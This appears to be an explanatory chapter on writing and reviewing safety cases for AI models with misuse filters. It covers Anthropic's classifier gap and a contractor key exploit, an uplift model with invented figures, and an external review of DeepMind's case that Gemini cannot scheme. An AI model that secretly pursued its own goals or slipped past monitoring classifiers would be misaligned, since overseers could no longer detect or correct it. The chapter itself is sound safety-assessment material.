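Anthropic's platforms for human feedback ran without the classifiers against biological weapons from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of the company's August 2026 risk report. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people who had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received the flagged traffic.

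Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about that period if the model missed little, but Anthropic concluded that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

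### Writing the safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes its definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. It distinguishes cases arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability from cases arguing that safeguards control it. A filtered pipeline needs the second kind. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) compares frontier AI with older safety-critical industries, where safety cases are an established technique. It considers some uses of frontier AI safety-critical too, because a failure could kill people or destroy property.

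For the invented service, a short safety case might have these parts:

- *Claim.* Until 31 January, at most 6% of attempts like those in the test will get a listed recipe within a single conversation.
- *Argument.* Every breach happens in one of the four states in the fault tree, so the total can't exceed the sum of the branches. The 6% uses the upper end of the interval for joint misses (5.4%), adds the other three branches and rounds up.
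- *Evidence.* The operator attaches the replay, the outage logs, the tests with a stage removed, and a written reason for every guess.
- *Conditions for withdrawal.* The claim lapses if someone shows a method with a higher success rate, if a filter turns out to be missing from any interface, if a threshold has moved, or if anyone changes a model or filter without repeating the tests.

The operator's own limit was 1%, so for the present build an honest safety case is a reason not to release the service.

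### From testers' hours to expected harm

A breach rate doesn't measure how much damage the breaches do. Clymer and colleagues try to account for that damage in their example safety case. Its main claim is that an assistant with safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. The case covers novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt.

The link is an *uplift model*, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the harm that would happen anyway. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year a, the damage from a successful one D, and how long attackers are willing to work before giving up. If f(t) is the distribution of that time and p(t) is the probability of success after time t, then

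expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this with the assistant and without it, and subtracts. (The printed formula for the world without an assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded model, presumably by mistake.)

The testers' results enter through p(t). If a set of requests takes 15 days with an unguarded model, and testers need another 15 days to get the same requests past the safeguards, then an attacker who works for 30 days has only the chance of success that 15 days would otherwise give. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and half of the attackers give up after 30 days and half after 90:

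| | Success after 30 days | Success after 90 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 1% | 0.12 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 1.2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 4% | 0.45 |

In this invented example, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 1.08 successful attacks a year to 0.33. If each attack causes $100 million of damage, the assistant still adds $33 million of damage a year, which the developer compares with its threshold.

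The model makes testers' hours relevant to a decision, but its result is only as accurate as the experts' guesses. A tenfold difference in the experts' estimates of the number of attempts changes the expected harm tenfold, however carefully the testers worked. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them cautious. Too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit. The method also works poorly when an attacker needs only a few requests, or when a threat has so many variants that no set of test requests represents them.

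The weakest part is probably the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. It rests on the developer's commitment to its procedures and the judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove the safeguards. But at Anthropic, an internal setting removed them by accident.

### A developer's argument and its correction

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to a published safety case for a deployed pipeline. For weapons that already exist, Anthropic describes a threat model, the relevant models and their capabilities, and the protections, including real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that other developers have also begun to explore documents based on safety cases and ways to estimate residual risk from safeguard tests.

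In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk as very low. After finding the unfiltered path, it raised its assessment for that month to low, because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The tests of the classifiers may have been sound, but the security argument omitted a path the classifiers didn't cover. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, which is the kind of revision a condition for withdrawal is meant to prompt.

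Developers can also change the conditions. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can significantly help an attacker and now covers AI that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models may provide significant help but don't meet the new threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026) welcomes the disclosures but expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it and seems harmless. He wants a much higher bar for such changes, especially when a decision depends on them. An operator could at least date each version of its conditions and publish the old wording beside the new.

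Outside reviewers can find faults that the developer's own staff accept. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that this section of the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had also seen unpublished material. According to Zvi, a trust that oversees Anthropic could request an external review of the August report but had not done so.

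### How quickly the operator must respond

A safety case that covers a period of time must also cover attacks that appear during that period. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that keeps testing after release and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then checked it by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the threshold because attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

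The simulation assumes that news of the jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. And if a jailbreak lets someone cause serious harm within days, a month is far too slow. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem.

The number of breaches depends on how long the operator takes to stop a method after the first breach. Suppose attackers share a method that works 30% of the time and use it 100 times a day on the invented service. If the operator takes ten days to notice the method and one more to block it, there are 330 breaches. Blocking it within an hour of noticing would prevent about 29 of them, while noticing it five days earlier would prevent 150.

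A second incident at Anthropic had this pattern. Some contractors had used a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but that model had been exposed for about two weeks. Containment took less than half a percent of the exposure time.

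Operators should therefore measure detection as well as repair. They can plant harmless marked items on every interface for the monitoring to find, and record how long someone takes to report them. Clymer and colleagues also recommend practising the response before release. For the invented service, the quickest response might be to refuse all questions about the chemicals on its list until testers have attacked the repaired build. This would inconvenience chemistry students for a few days, but the operator can't recall a recipe once someone has it.

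### What a reviewer should ask to see

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried out such a review. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. They praised the case as unusually explicit, but it didn't define severe harm, and they had to supply a definition themselves. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant one team or all of Google. Their subject wasn't misuse, but most of their requests apply to a filtered pipeline as well. A reviewer should ask for:

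- *The decision that the case supports, and its expiry date.* Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used its case to decide anything.
- *A map of every interface*, including those for staff, contractors and testers, with the result of a harmless-phrase test on each.
- *The definition of a breach and the adversary profile*, with the rule for counting attempts.
- *Raw counts for the assembled pipeline*, including how many attempts were truly different.
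- *The fault tree, with guesses marked.* The reviewer should draw up a separate list of ways to cause harm before reading the developer's, since it's hard to notice what a list leaves out after reading it.
- *Detection times from drills*, and proof that logging works wherever the filters do.
- *Every version of the conditions for withdrawal*, with dates and reasons for changes.
- *Known objections*, including those that the developer couldn't answer.

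The reviewer should also try to write the best argument that the claim is false. Barrett and colleagues did this for three alternative arguments and looked for real events that contradicted the case's assumptions. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone needing to hide anything. They also tried to weigh the evidence with a formal theory of confirmation, which led them to examine it more closely but produced numbers they couldn't use. A reviewer with little time should therefore probably start with the map.
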